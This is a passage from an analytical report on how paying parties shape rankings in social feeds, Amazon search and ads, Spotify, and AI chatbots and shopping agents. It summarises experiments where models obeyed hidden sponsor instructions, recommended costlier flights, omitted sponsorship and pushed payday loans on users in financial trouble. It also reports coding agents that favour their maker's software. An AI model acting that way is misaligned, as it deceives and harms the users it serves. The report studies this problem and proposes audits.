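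Ranking by what users said they wanted had a drawback too. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and picked the ten the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection.

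### Experiments on live feeds

During the 2020 US election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the usual ranking. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but Milli and colleagues report no significant effect on how they felt about political opponents. A companion study found that reshares spread political news without detectably changing people's beliefs or opinions.

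These results count against the claim that ranking by engagement is what divides people, at least over three months. They do not show that the ranking serves users, because a platform earns money from the extra time users spend on it whether or not their opinions change. The experiments also changed only some users' feeds, while politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else's feeds. If the Polish party's account is right, much of the effect comes from what people post, which such an experiment can't measure.

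Researchers can now test a different ranking without a platform's permission. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes experiments that changed feeds in real time, including one that re-ranked posts to reduce partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes. Another let users sort their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom.

The largest of the recent trials tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report that a ranking can reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed a browser extension that could reorder posts and add new ones. The researchers randomly assigned one seventh of them to each alternative ranking and two sevenths to a control group.

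If a platform can reduce hostility without losing engagement, its financial interest does not require a hostile feed. The original weights would look more like the result of drift, or of nobody testing alternatives, than something needed to fund a free service. But only 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week, and the trial recruited people who did at least 30 percent of their social media use on a desktop computer, so a platform would want to see the same result on phones before relying on it.

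### When a shop ranks its own products

In an online shop, sellers pay for prominence, and the shop gains when people buy its own brands. Amazon, for example, sells advertising in its search results and also sells its own products, such as the Amazon Basics range.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record what a panel of volunteers saw when they searched Amazon. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than products with similar observable characteristics, and their advantage was 30 to 60 percent as large as that of sponsored products.

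Waldfogel (2024) used fewer controls and found a larger gap. In *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, he analysed more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites. Amazon's own products ranked on average 24 positions higher than other products with the same basic characteristics. This advantage was also large compared with those of 142 other popular brands.

Both comparisons are limited because researchers cannot observe everything that matters to shoppers. Two kettles may have the same price and star rating, but if buyers return one far less often, a ranking that served shoppers would put it first. Waldfogel himself warns that comparing ranks in this way may not give convincing evidence of bias.

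The gap narrowed shortly after the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that bans it from favouring its own products. Those products are unlikely to have become worse in those months, so at least part of their earlier advantage probably came from choices about ranking. The findings also depend on what is measured. An analysis of three of Amazon's national marketplaces that measured how visible each offer was across the whole site, instead of its position in particular searches, found almost no sign of self-preferencing.

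Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) call a ranking biased if it falls short of the best achievable combination of benefits to buyers and sellers, however the two are weighted. Suppose one ranking gives buyers 10 units of benefit and sellers 4, a second gives them 6 and 9, and a third gives them 6 and 7. The third is biased because the second is better for sellers and no worse for buyers. The second is not biased under this definition, even if the shop chose it because sellers paid. A shop can therefore favour sellers over buyers and still pass the test, as long as it does not waste benefits that either group could have had.

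### Amazon's search advertising

In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sued Amazon over its market power. The FTC accused the company of replacing relevant search results with paid advertisements and deliberately showing more "junk ads". Within Amazon, an irrelevant or barely relevant advertisement was called a "defect". According to the complaint, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives at a meeting to "accept more defects" (Fortune, 2023). The FTC says Amazon earned more from advertising than it lost by making search worse. According to the trade publication Marketing Dive, the FTC also claims that executives acknowledged the harm and that the practice steered shoppers towards more expensive goods.

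If the FTC proves this, it will have shown that Amazon knew users were losing out and weighed that loss against its revenue, which the studies of Amazon's own brands could not show. So far these are allegations based on selected documents. In autumn 2024 a judge allowed the case to proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024).

The trial was due in October 2026, but the judge moved it to 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Amazon asked the court on 16 October 2026 to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign page that opposes the company. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reported on 30 November that both sides had filed their final pretrial answers and that the March date still stood.

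On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states filed a second suit against Amazon, on behalf of advertisers. Amazon had told them that it ran "second-price" auctions, in which the winner pays just enough to beat the next advertiser. According to the complaint, Amazon secretly added a "soft reserve price" from 2019, which an internal document described as a hidden surcharge.

An invented auction shows how this works. Suppose Amazon ranks advertisements by multiplying the bid by the chance of a click.

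| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | $2.00 | 10% | 0.20 |
| Y | $3.00 | 5% | 0.15 |

X wins. In a second-price auction, it pays just over $1.50, the least it would need to bid to beat Y. With a soft reserve of $1.80, it pays $1.80. With a soft reserve of $2.50, which is above its bid, it pays its full bid of $2.00. The shopper sees X's advertisement each time, but an advertiser who knew about the reserve might have bid less.

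The FTC says that the share of winners in Amazon's ad auctions who paid their full bid rose from 30–40 percent in 2021 to about 80 percent in 2024, and that Amazon gained tens of billions of dollars. In later filings, the FTC claims that Amazon raised some prices by up to 250 percent, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*.

Amazon does not deny using soft reserves. It says they are common in the industry, that it has told advertisers since 2018 that they could pay up to their bid, and that the FTC relies on a few outdated training materials. It adds that the average cost per click stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, while the average winning bid fell by half. That would mean winners now pay about twice as large a share of their bids, which fits the FTC's description of the auction but does not establish whether Amazon deceived advertisers.

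Amazon also says it increasingly ranks advertisements by relevance, and that about 92 percent of the ads it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid. This suggests that sellers cannot simply buy the top place, but it does not show that Amazon gave up revenue for shoppers. Advertisers pay only when someone clicks, so in the example Amazon can earn up to 20 cents each time it shows X, the more relevant ad from the lower bidder, but only 15 cents each time it shows Y.

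Paid placement can also help shoppers discover newer products. A ranking based on past sales would otherwise keep favouring whatever had already sold. Amazon says its early search results favoured established products with many reviews, which made it hard for newer ones to appear. People who searched for phone cables saw old best-sellers until advertisements showed them portable chargers.

### A lower royalty in return for more plays

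In 2020, the music service Spotify launched a programme called Discovery Mode, in which artists and labels choose tracks for its algorithms to favour and accept lower royalties in exchange. Spotify keeps roughly 30 percent of the royalties those tracks earn in the parts of the service where the programme applies, according to a Forbes report relayed by Particle News.

Suppose a track normally earns $4 per thousand plays. Under Discovery Mode it earns $2.80, so the label needs 43 percent more plays to break even. Spotify keeps $1.20 per thousand plays whenever an enrolled track replaces one that isn't enrolled, even if the listener likes both equally. If every label enrolled every track, none would gain an advantage, and all would earn 30 percent less.

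In *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify*, filed in November 2025, a subscriber calls the programme a modern form of "payola", the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play records. She claims that she kept hearing the same major-label songs in playlists that Spotify described as personalised. That is weak evidence that payment influenced the playlists, because popular songs would also appear often in an unpaid ranking.

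Spotify called the suit "nonsense", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*. Spotify says Discovery Mode applies only to radio, autoplay and certain mixes, does not affect playlists its editors compile, and is disclosed in the app and on its website. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether payment affects the ranking than about whether listeners know it does. Listeners cannot tell from a general notice which songs are playing because the label accepted a lower royalty.

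### Telling a payer's interest from users' clicks

A platform can put the payer's gain directly into the formula by adding a term to the score:

score = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ + λm,

where m is what the platform earns from showing the item and λ is how much that counts. If λ is zero, two songs with the same predicted responses rank equally, whatever royalty their labels accept. If changing only the royalty moves a song up, the ranking serves the payer to that extent. Outsiders can look for such effects with test accounts or browsing data that users donate, though they rarely know m. The same question arises for chatbots that carry advertising.

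Even with λ at zero, a ranking can serve the payer through the weights it gives users' actions. In the example of the holiday photo and the political attack, suppose surveys show that users value a post that prompts a comment three times as much as one that prompts a like. With a weight of 3 on comments, the photo still ranks first, scoring 0.23 to the attack's 0.17. If the company uses 30 because that brings more people back each day, the attack ranks first. Both rankings use users' behaviour, but the second gives comments extra weight for the company's benefit. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the surveys and the records of why the company chose the weight. European disclosure rules may make some of this information easier to obtain.

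Retraining can entrench a payer's advantage here, as it did with the insurer's refusals, because people click most on what they see first. Suppose a shop lifts its own kettle to the top of the results, where 10 percent of shoppers click on it, while only 4 percent click on an equally good kettle in fifth place. If the shop trains its next model on those clicks without allowing for position, the model will learn that shoppers prefer the shop's kettle and keep it at the top, even after the shop removes the original boost. Training on clicks from randomly ordered results would prevent this.

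## Do chatbots side with the companies that pay for them?

A shopper who distrusts the first product on a search page can scroll down to the others. A chatbot often recommends only one or two products and explains its choice in fluent prose, so the user may never learn what it left out. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that the model that answers the question also chooses which products to highlight and how to describe them.

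In experiments, most chatbots favour a sponsor when the company that deploys them suggests it. Researchers know much less about how commercial chatbots behave, because outsiders can rarely read the instructions that deployers give them.

### Where a sponsor can enter

| Route | What the sponsor's money changes | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instructions | Text that the deployer puts ahead of the user's question | Tested in experiments; deployers rarely publish their instructions |
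| Auction | Which advertisement appears, or how the answer describes a product | Advertisements near answers are in commercial use; auctions over the wording are known from papers |
| Training on advertisers' preferences | The scores that decide how strongly an answer promotes a product | Known from papers |
| Tools | The product lists and search results that an AI agent reads | In commercial use on a small share of public tools |

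Hidden instructions are the easiest way to make a chatbot favour a company, since the deployer only has to write a sentence. They may also do little harm to the quality of the chatbot's other answers. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), telling chatbots to serve advertisements lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2 percent.

Companies already sell advertisements near AI-written answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended advertising to the AI-written summaries in its desktop search results in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, OpenAI's advertisements were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year. When OpenAI announced the test, it said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and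 colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT shows advertisements below the answer, separate from the text. This placement does not show whether the answer would have been the same if nobody had paid.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, propose a similar separation for advertisements inside an answer. The chatbot first writes its answer without any advertising. An auction then places ready-made, labelled advertisements between the paragraphs, and the original sentences stay as they were. Advertisers bid on broad subjects such as hotels or airlines, so they never see the user's question. The platform estimates what a place in the answer is worth to an advertiser by adding up

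bid for each subject × probability that the place concerns that subject.

Suppose a chatbot plans a trip, and the platform estimates an 80 percent chance that the gap after one paragraph concerns hotels and a 20 percent chance that it concerns airlines. A hotel chain's bid of 10 cents for hotels is then worth 8 cents in that gap, and an airline's bid of 30 cents for airlines is worth 6 cents. The hotel chain wins despite its lower bid and pays 6 cents, the value that the airline loses by not appearing.

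This design prevents a sponsor from rewriting a particular answer, but it does not stop the drift described earlier, in which a company keeps whichever version of its system earns most. Every extra paragraph about hotels gives the company more advertising space to sell, so it could end up with a chatbot that talks about hotels at length. Xu and colleagues also define the welfare their auction should maximise as the gains of advertisers and the platform, not those of users. In their small survey of 48 people, 65 percent called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4 percent called them acceptable.

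Liu and colleagues let advertisers pay to change the chatbot's answer itself. In their food court example, when the advertiser's influence is weak, the chatbot mentions the Thai restaurant alongside a Sichuan competitor. When the influence is strong, it calls the Thai restaurant the best choice and warns the user against skipping it. The language model representing the restaurant would learn from the restaurant marketing team's data. If the model representing users penalises sales talk less than real users would, the platform will unknowingly choose settings that are too promotional.

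### Flights, study tools and payday loans

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, behave when a deployer's instructions favour a sponsor. They listed seven conflicts of interest, such as a choice between two equal products at different prices, a sponsored product with a flaw, and a sponsored service that would harm the user.

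Most of the experiments used a flight-booking assistant. It had hidden instructions, worded as a suggestion, to prioritise airlines that paid the booking company a commission. In the simplest test, the user asked for a recommendation and the assistant chose between two flights with comparable schedules. The sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time.

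In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the assistant brought up a sponsored alternative anyway and, if so, whether it left out the price or the sponsorship. In a further test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had hidden instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short loans at very high cost. The table shows the results for five of the models, as percentages.

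| Model | Recommended the dearer flight | Left out the alternative's price | Left out its sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83 | 0 | 37 | 60 or more |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70 | 24 | 69 | 60 or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50 | 3 | 89 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37 | 0 | 70 | 60 or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28 | 0 | 98 | 0–1 |

The models rank differently from column to column. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely to recommend the more expensive flight or a payday lender, but when it mentioned a sponsored alternative, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

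Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. The assistants steered users through what they praised and what they omitted. Because the researchers chose the sponsors at random, an impartial assistant should call the sponsored flight better at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in at least 93 percent of the cases where it mentioned the alternative, and Claude 4.5 Opus in at most 4 percent.

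Some models also promoted services that users did not need. When models had instructions to promote study services and a user asked for help with a maths problem, every model tried to solve it. Grok 4.1 Fast still advertised a service in 47 percent of its answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25 percent, while GPT-5.1 never did.

### Who gets the expensive recommendation

On average, models recommended the more expensive flight 64 percent of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job, and 49 percent of the time to users who seemed poorer. Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap by raising the rate for users who seemed richer by about 17 points.

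Wu and colleagues also estimated how much weight a model gives to each side. In their formula, the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight (the logarithm of the chance that it does so divided by the chance that it does not) are

α + β × (C − S)/W + γ × r × S.

S is the price of the sponsored flight, C the price of the cheaper one, W the user's wealth and r the commission rate. A higher β means the model gives more weight to the user's loss, and a higher γ means it gives more weight to the company's income. The constant α is the tendency to favour the sponsor that neither the user's loss nor the company's income explains. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but few responded consistently to the commission.

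Maier and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated this test on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For a user with $5,000, the model recommended the more expensive flight in 71, 70 and 71 of 100 trials at commissions of 1, 10 and 20 percent. By contrast, raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by almost 80 percentage points.

A system that weighed the payer's gain against the user's loss would behave differently. At the midpoints of the price ranges, the more expensive flight costs the user an extra $750, while a 1 percent commission on it earns the company $13.50. In the weighted model from earlier, the payer's weight would have to exceed 0.98 for a system to recommend that flight. GPT-3.5 recommended it most of the time to users with at least $5,000, apparently because the instructions mentioned sponsors, regardless of the commission. A deployer that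 expects a model to promote sponsors only when the commission justifies it may therefore cost its customers far more than it earns.

A deployer also cannot assume that a good instruction will work. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many favoured sponsors less. But under the same instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the more expensive flight more than 90 percent of the time.

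### Are the models just following orders?

In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objects that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions, which is what their makers want. It adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best, and that richer travellers might reasonably pay more for a better airline.

The objection is right that these results do not show that ChatGPT or any travel site steers its customers, because Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves. The point about better airlines is weaker, because the researchers picked the sponsors at random. A preference for Emirates could explain some individual choices, but over many trials each airline should appear both as the sponsored option and as the unsponsored one.

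Obedience also can't fully explain why models promoted payday loans. The instructions were to promote the lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". An expensive loan rarely benefits someone who already can't pay their bills, so a model that followed this condition would usually not have mentioned the lenders. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, which suggests that a model can consider the harm and still follow a deployer's instructions.

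### Repeating the experiment

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues had also tested. The replication nearly went wrong because the original paper did not describe several technical choices, each of which changed a result by tens of percentage points.

Both teams used another language model as a judge to classify the answers. Maier and colleagues first limited the judge's output to 64 tokens, or about 50 words. Some judges used it all on reasoning and never gave a verdict, and the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7 percent. Several models also put their answers in a part of the output meant for reasoning, so the software saved a blank reply. Finally, when the judge had access to a model's private reasoning, it counted the word "sponsor" there as disclosure to the user.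 This cut the measured rate of undisclosed sponsorship to 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original results.

After these corrections, the ten open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight 47 percent of the time on average, with rates ranging from 17 to 81 percent. All ten recommended it more often to richer users, although the difference was statistically significant for only three.

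Some of the measurements depend heavily on the judge. Three judges read the same 1,000 answers from the flight-recommendation test, and their estimates of how often models chose the sponsor ranged from 47 to 71 percent. Two judges found undisclosed sponsorship in about a third of answers, while the other found it in 5 percent. The high rates of undisclosed sponsorship in the original experiment came from a single judge, so they are less certain than the rates for more expensive flights.

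### A request that removes most of the effect

Maier and colleagues then tested whether a user could change the recommendation by adding one of four short requests to the user's message. They left the hidden instructions unchanged. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
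| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the last request also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest flight. Without a table, that instruction had nearly the same effect on the open-weight models. The experiment didn't test a request for a table alone, so it can't show how much the table adds. Giving the model a rule that leaves little room for judgement clearly helps.

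Such a rule is easy to write for two similar flights, but someone choosing a mattress or an insurance policy often doesn't know what to compare, and may be asking the chatbot for that reason. A table would not help much if the chatbot could choose columns that favour the sponsor. Users also have to suspect a problem before they think of the remedy.

The payday loan case is harder still. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues did not try the added requests in this test. They argue that a person in financial distress cannot compare offers, and that only the model's safety training can prevent the recommendation.

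The count of 958 may be slightly too high. The researchers searched for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so an answer that warned against such loans would also count as a promotion. They checked 30 answers and estimated the error at under 2 percent, but that sample is too small to establish so low a figure. Even if all 30 were genuine promotions, the true error could be almost 10 percent. An error of that size would not change the conclusion.

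### Do people notice?

Salvi and colleagues tested the effect on people by asking 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and later offering them the book or a $1 bonus. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five chatbots. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

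| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

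The last column shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, which accounts for most of the low scores. Only 22 percent of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but the books they named were usually sponsored.

Position alone had little effect, while persuasion nearly tripled how often users chose sponsored books. The warning and labels reduced that rate by about 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A rule that only requires chatbots to label advertisements might therefore do little to protect users, at least when the chatbot is allowed to argue for the sponsor. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive, but users still chose sponsored books far more often with it than with the search page.

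The five chatbots did not differ significantly, although they included Claude Opus 4.5, which had resisted sponsors more than most in the flight experiment. Models in that experiment received only a suggestion to favour sponsors, whereas here they were ordered to persuade. A model's resistance to a mild suggestion may not predict how it responds to an order.

It is less clear that the participants lost anything. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. People whom a chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking the dollar, and learning of the promotion lowered the share who kept it by only about 5 percentage points. A sponsor with a bad product would have more reason to pay for persuasion, but this experiment does not show how readers would fare if the sponsored books were worse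 than the rest.

### When software does the shopping

Some AI agents make purchases as well as giving advice. *CAVEAT* (2026) sets up a test shop that places its preferred products in labelled, sponsored positions near the top of the search results. The shop also gives those products badges and shows their existing ratings and reviews more prominently, but it fabricates no reviews. An agent could get round the shop's ordering by re-sorting or filtering the results, but it may instead take a paid position as a sign of quality. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, earlier experiments found that sponsored tags, list positions and promotional wording all affect which products agents choose.

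The shop, which is the payer here, can exert this influence through the page without giving the agent any instructions. An agent that works loyally for its user can therefore still end up serving the shop.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) varies whom a shopping agent acts for. This kind of comparison can distinguish divided loyalty from poor judgement. If an agent finds the best product when it acts for the buyer but recommends a worse one when it acts for the seller, it was able to find the better product both times.

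*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* concerns the questions an agent asks. An assistant that asks about the colour and size of a sofa but never about the budget can recommend an expensive one that matches everything the user said. The paper's experiments use simulated shoppers, so they can't show how people would respond.

Agents also read advertisements in the results their tools return. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an AI model to call outside services such as a flight search. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 public MCP services and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57 percent. Advertisements appeared in the results of 226 services.

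Operators of these services placed the advertisements themselves in about half of the 226 cases. Most were links that earn the operator a commission if someone buys, and such a link may be attached to a result the service would have returned anyway. The researchers found only 197 sponsored items, on nine services, of the kind that could change which results an agent receives or their order. The count is a minimum, because another 159,724 services required a login.

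Advertising in AI tools is rare so far, but it is poorly labelled. Only 9.3 percent of the advertisements carried an explicit label, and 42.2 percent had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or why the advertisement was selected. About two thirds of the links hid where they led. The advertisements often changed when a query showed intent to buy, but each tool's labelling stayed the same.

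When a tool returns a labelled advertisement, the model may leave the label out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools mark each paid item in a standard field, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model wrote. This would cover advertisements that come through tools, but not a deployer's own instructions to favour a sponsor.

### Medical assistants that carry drug advertising

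OpenEvidence, an assistant that answers doctors' questions from medical research, is free to American clinicians and earns money from advertising. Drug makers have an obvious reason to advertise there. Practice Fusion offered free medical records under a similar arrangement, although selling an advertisement is very different from letting the advertiser edit the advice.

Keeping advertisements apart from answers removes the most direct form of influence, but the company that runs the chatbot may still earn more from some answers than from others. Suppose a drug maker pays $2 each time it advertises beside an answer that mentions its drug. If one version of the chatbot mentions the drug in 30,000 answers a month and another in 20,000, the first earns $20,000 more a month. A company that compares versions by revenue would keep the first, even if its advertising staff never saw an answer.

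The experiments on flights, books and loans do not show how often this happens in medicine. Models may be more careful about drugs than about airfares, but they also promoted payday lenders, so high stakes alone do not guarantee caution. Asking for the cheapest option is also of little help to a doctor, who has to weigh benefits, side effects and the patient's other illnesses. A fair test would need a clinical standard for each question, just as investigators could compare the opioid alert with a guideline.

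### What developers let deployers ask for

Models generally give a deployer's instructions priority over a user's. Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal for such a hierarchy by Wallace and colleagues. The hierarchy helps a bank, for example, stop customers from talking its chatbot out of security rules, but it also gives a sponsor's hidden suggestion more authority than the user's request. One of OpenAI's open-weight models still recommended the sponsored flight 13 percent of the time after the user asked it to disregard such suggestions.

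Developers limit the authority of the companies that deploy their chatbots. Anthropic's constitution, its published account of how Claude should behave, lets deployers restrict and adjust what Claude does for users but not turn it against users' interests. OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks deployers above users, but neither can override certain rules. Both documents allow ordinary commercial uses, such as a shop's assistant that discusses only the shop's products.

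Limits of this kind are easier to apply to a payday loan than to an expensive flight. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the loan, as one would expect under Anthropic's rule, but it recommended the more expensive flight 28 percent of the time. It is also unclear whether a chatbot works against users when it doesn't mention a sponsor they haven't asked about. Wu and colleagues note that this omission may break US rules on deceptive advertising. They argue that websites should share responsibility for their chatbots' behaviour with the companies that build the models, because most models become fairer when a deployer tells them to be.

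### Favouring the maker without being told

A sponsor's instruction stops working when the deployer deletes it, but a preference learned in training remains whichever company deploys the model, and the user has no instruction to override.

*The Quiet Bundling* tested coding agents that could choose which AI company's software to call. Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's software more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When the researchers told each agent that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. When agents designed an evaluation system, they also tended to give their own model the most authoritative role.

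Each choice benefits the maker, since a programmer who builds on a company's software is likely to keep paying for it, but that doesn't mean the company trained its model to win customers. An agent might prefer its maker's software because it saw more examples of it in training, and that preference can be reasonable if the agent makes fewer mistakes with familiar tools. Anthropic's constitution says that the company's interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice, apart from harms for which Anthropic would be responsible. If Claude's preference has no technical justification, it conflicts with that rule even if nobody intended it.

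*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for advice in several fields repeatedly ranked AI as the best option. This preference could also help the maker's competitors, so it is weaker evidence of a particular company's influence. The models may simply have learned it from years of enthusiastic writing about AI. Comparing them with a model trained on the same text by an organisation that sells no AI products would help show whether the preference comes from the company or the text.

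## How could an outsider detect a payer's influence?

Patients, journalists and researchers rarely see a company's code, contracts or emails. To measure a payer's influence, they can try to find or create cases in which the payer's stake differs.

### Identical cases with different payers

In a paired test, an auditor writes two versions of each of several realistic cases, differing only in who pays or in which option earns money for the company that runs the system. For a claims tool, one version might name a plan that pays the vendor a flat fee, and the other a plan that lets the vendor keep part of the savings. The auditor submits both versions in random order and compares the decisions.

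The auditor needs enough cases to tell a real difference from chance. If the two denial rates are p₁ and p₂, and each version gets its own set of cases, the number needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)².

An outsider comparing two versions of a system needs about 1,770 cases per version to tell a 13 percent denial rate from a 10 percent rate, and about 14,700 per version to tell 11 percent from 10. These sample sizes limit the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent and give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the given size.

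Submitting each case twice, once when a refusal earns nothing and once when it is profitable, can reduce the number of cases needed, because differences between patients no longer add noise. Suppose the system refuses 10 of every 100 cases when a refusal earns nothing, and the same 10 plus 3 more when it is profitable. Detecting that difference takes about 260 pairs. But if the system is erratic, it might refuse 8 cases in 100 only in the profitable version and 5 only in the other. The difference is still 3 points, but detecting it takes about 1,130 pairs.

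Language models often change their answers when a question is merely reworded. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. When they reworded a sentence instead, it changed 14.1 percent. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than rewording did. The same method did find gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so it can detect a real effect.

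An auditor should therefore make a third copy of each case that keeps the payer but rewords about as much text as the payer's name and details take up. The auditor should also count the changes in each direction. Suppose switching the payer changes 150 decisions in 1,000. If 80 become refusals and 70 become approvals, the payer gains only 10 refusals overall, but if 120 become refusals and 30 become approvals, it gains 90.

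The smallest effect an audit can detect also depends on the model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) calculated this limit for the decision to offer a patient an opioid. When the prompt stated the patient's race or sex, the limit was 1.3 percentage points for a small Llama model and 4.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Studies that vary the patient's insurance

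Several recent studies have varied the patient's insurance in prompts to medical models. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) described a patient with two weeks of headaches, blurred vision and morning nausea, symptoms that need urgent attention whoever has them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room in 63 percent of runs when the patient had private insurance and in 100 percent when the patient was uninsured. With 30 runs of each version, the true figure for the insured patient could be from about 46 to 78 percent, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

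The test did not isolate insurance, however, because the insured patient also mentioned a job in finance. The difference is also not clearly a mistake. American emergency rooms must treat people who cannot pay, so an uninsured patient may have nowhere else to go. The difference also runs against the interest of a hospital that wants paying patients.

Wong found that the models' explanations barely changed between versions. In a related test, Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room more often to patients from poorer postcodes, yet none of its 2,100 explanations mentioned income or location. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the effect.

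In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added a phrase about insurance to 352 real cases from a children's emergency department and told the models to ignore such information. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed its urgency rating in about 20 percent of cases, whether the child was described as insured or uninsured. It rated the case as less urgent 18 percent of the time when the child was described as insured and 14 percent when described as uninsured. Across all the phrases tested, including ones about race and arrival time, it changed 16 percent of its ratings, so much of the 20 percent probably comes from adding any phrase at all.

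Two of their checks would be useful in any paired test. They ran each unchanged case five times, and dropped a model whose five answers all agreed in fewer than 4 percent of cases. They also added facts that should matter, such as a seizure on arrival, because a system that ignores everything added to a case would otherwise seem perfectly fair.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* that three Chinese models were 4.5 percentage points less likely to suggest another facility for insured patients than for uninsured patients with identical symptoms. This difference would suit a hospital, and the researchers suggest that it reflects Chinese hospitals' wish to avoid patients who may not pay. But the models could have learned the pattern from text about how hospitals behave, without any hospital influencing them.

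These studies vary the patient's insurance but not who profits from the answer, so they cannot measure payer influence. To test for influence, an auditor would keep the patient's insurance the same and change the vendor's contract. The auditor would also have to match coverage rules, which may differ between two plans. Outsiders can run such tests on public chatbots, but submitting invented patients to an insurer could be fraud.

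### A change in how the vendor earns money

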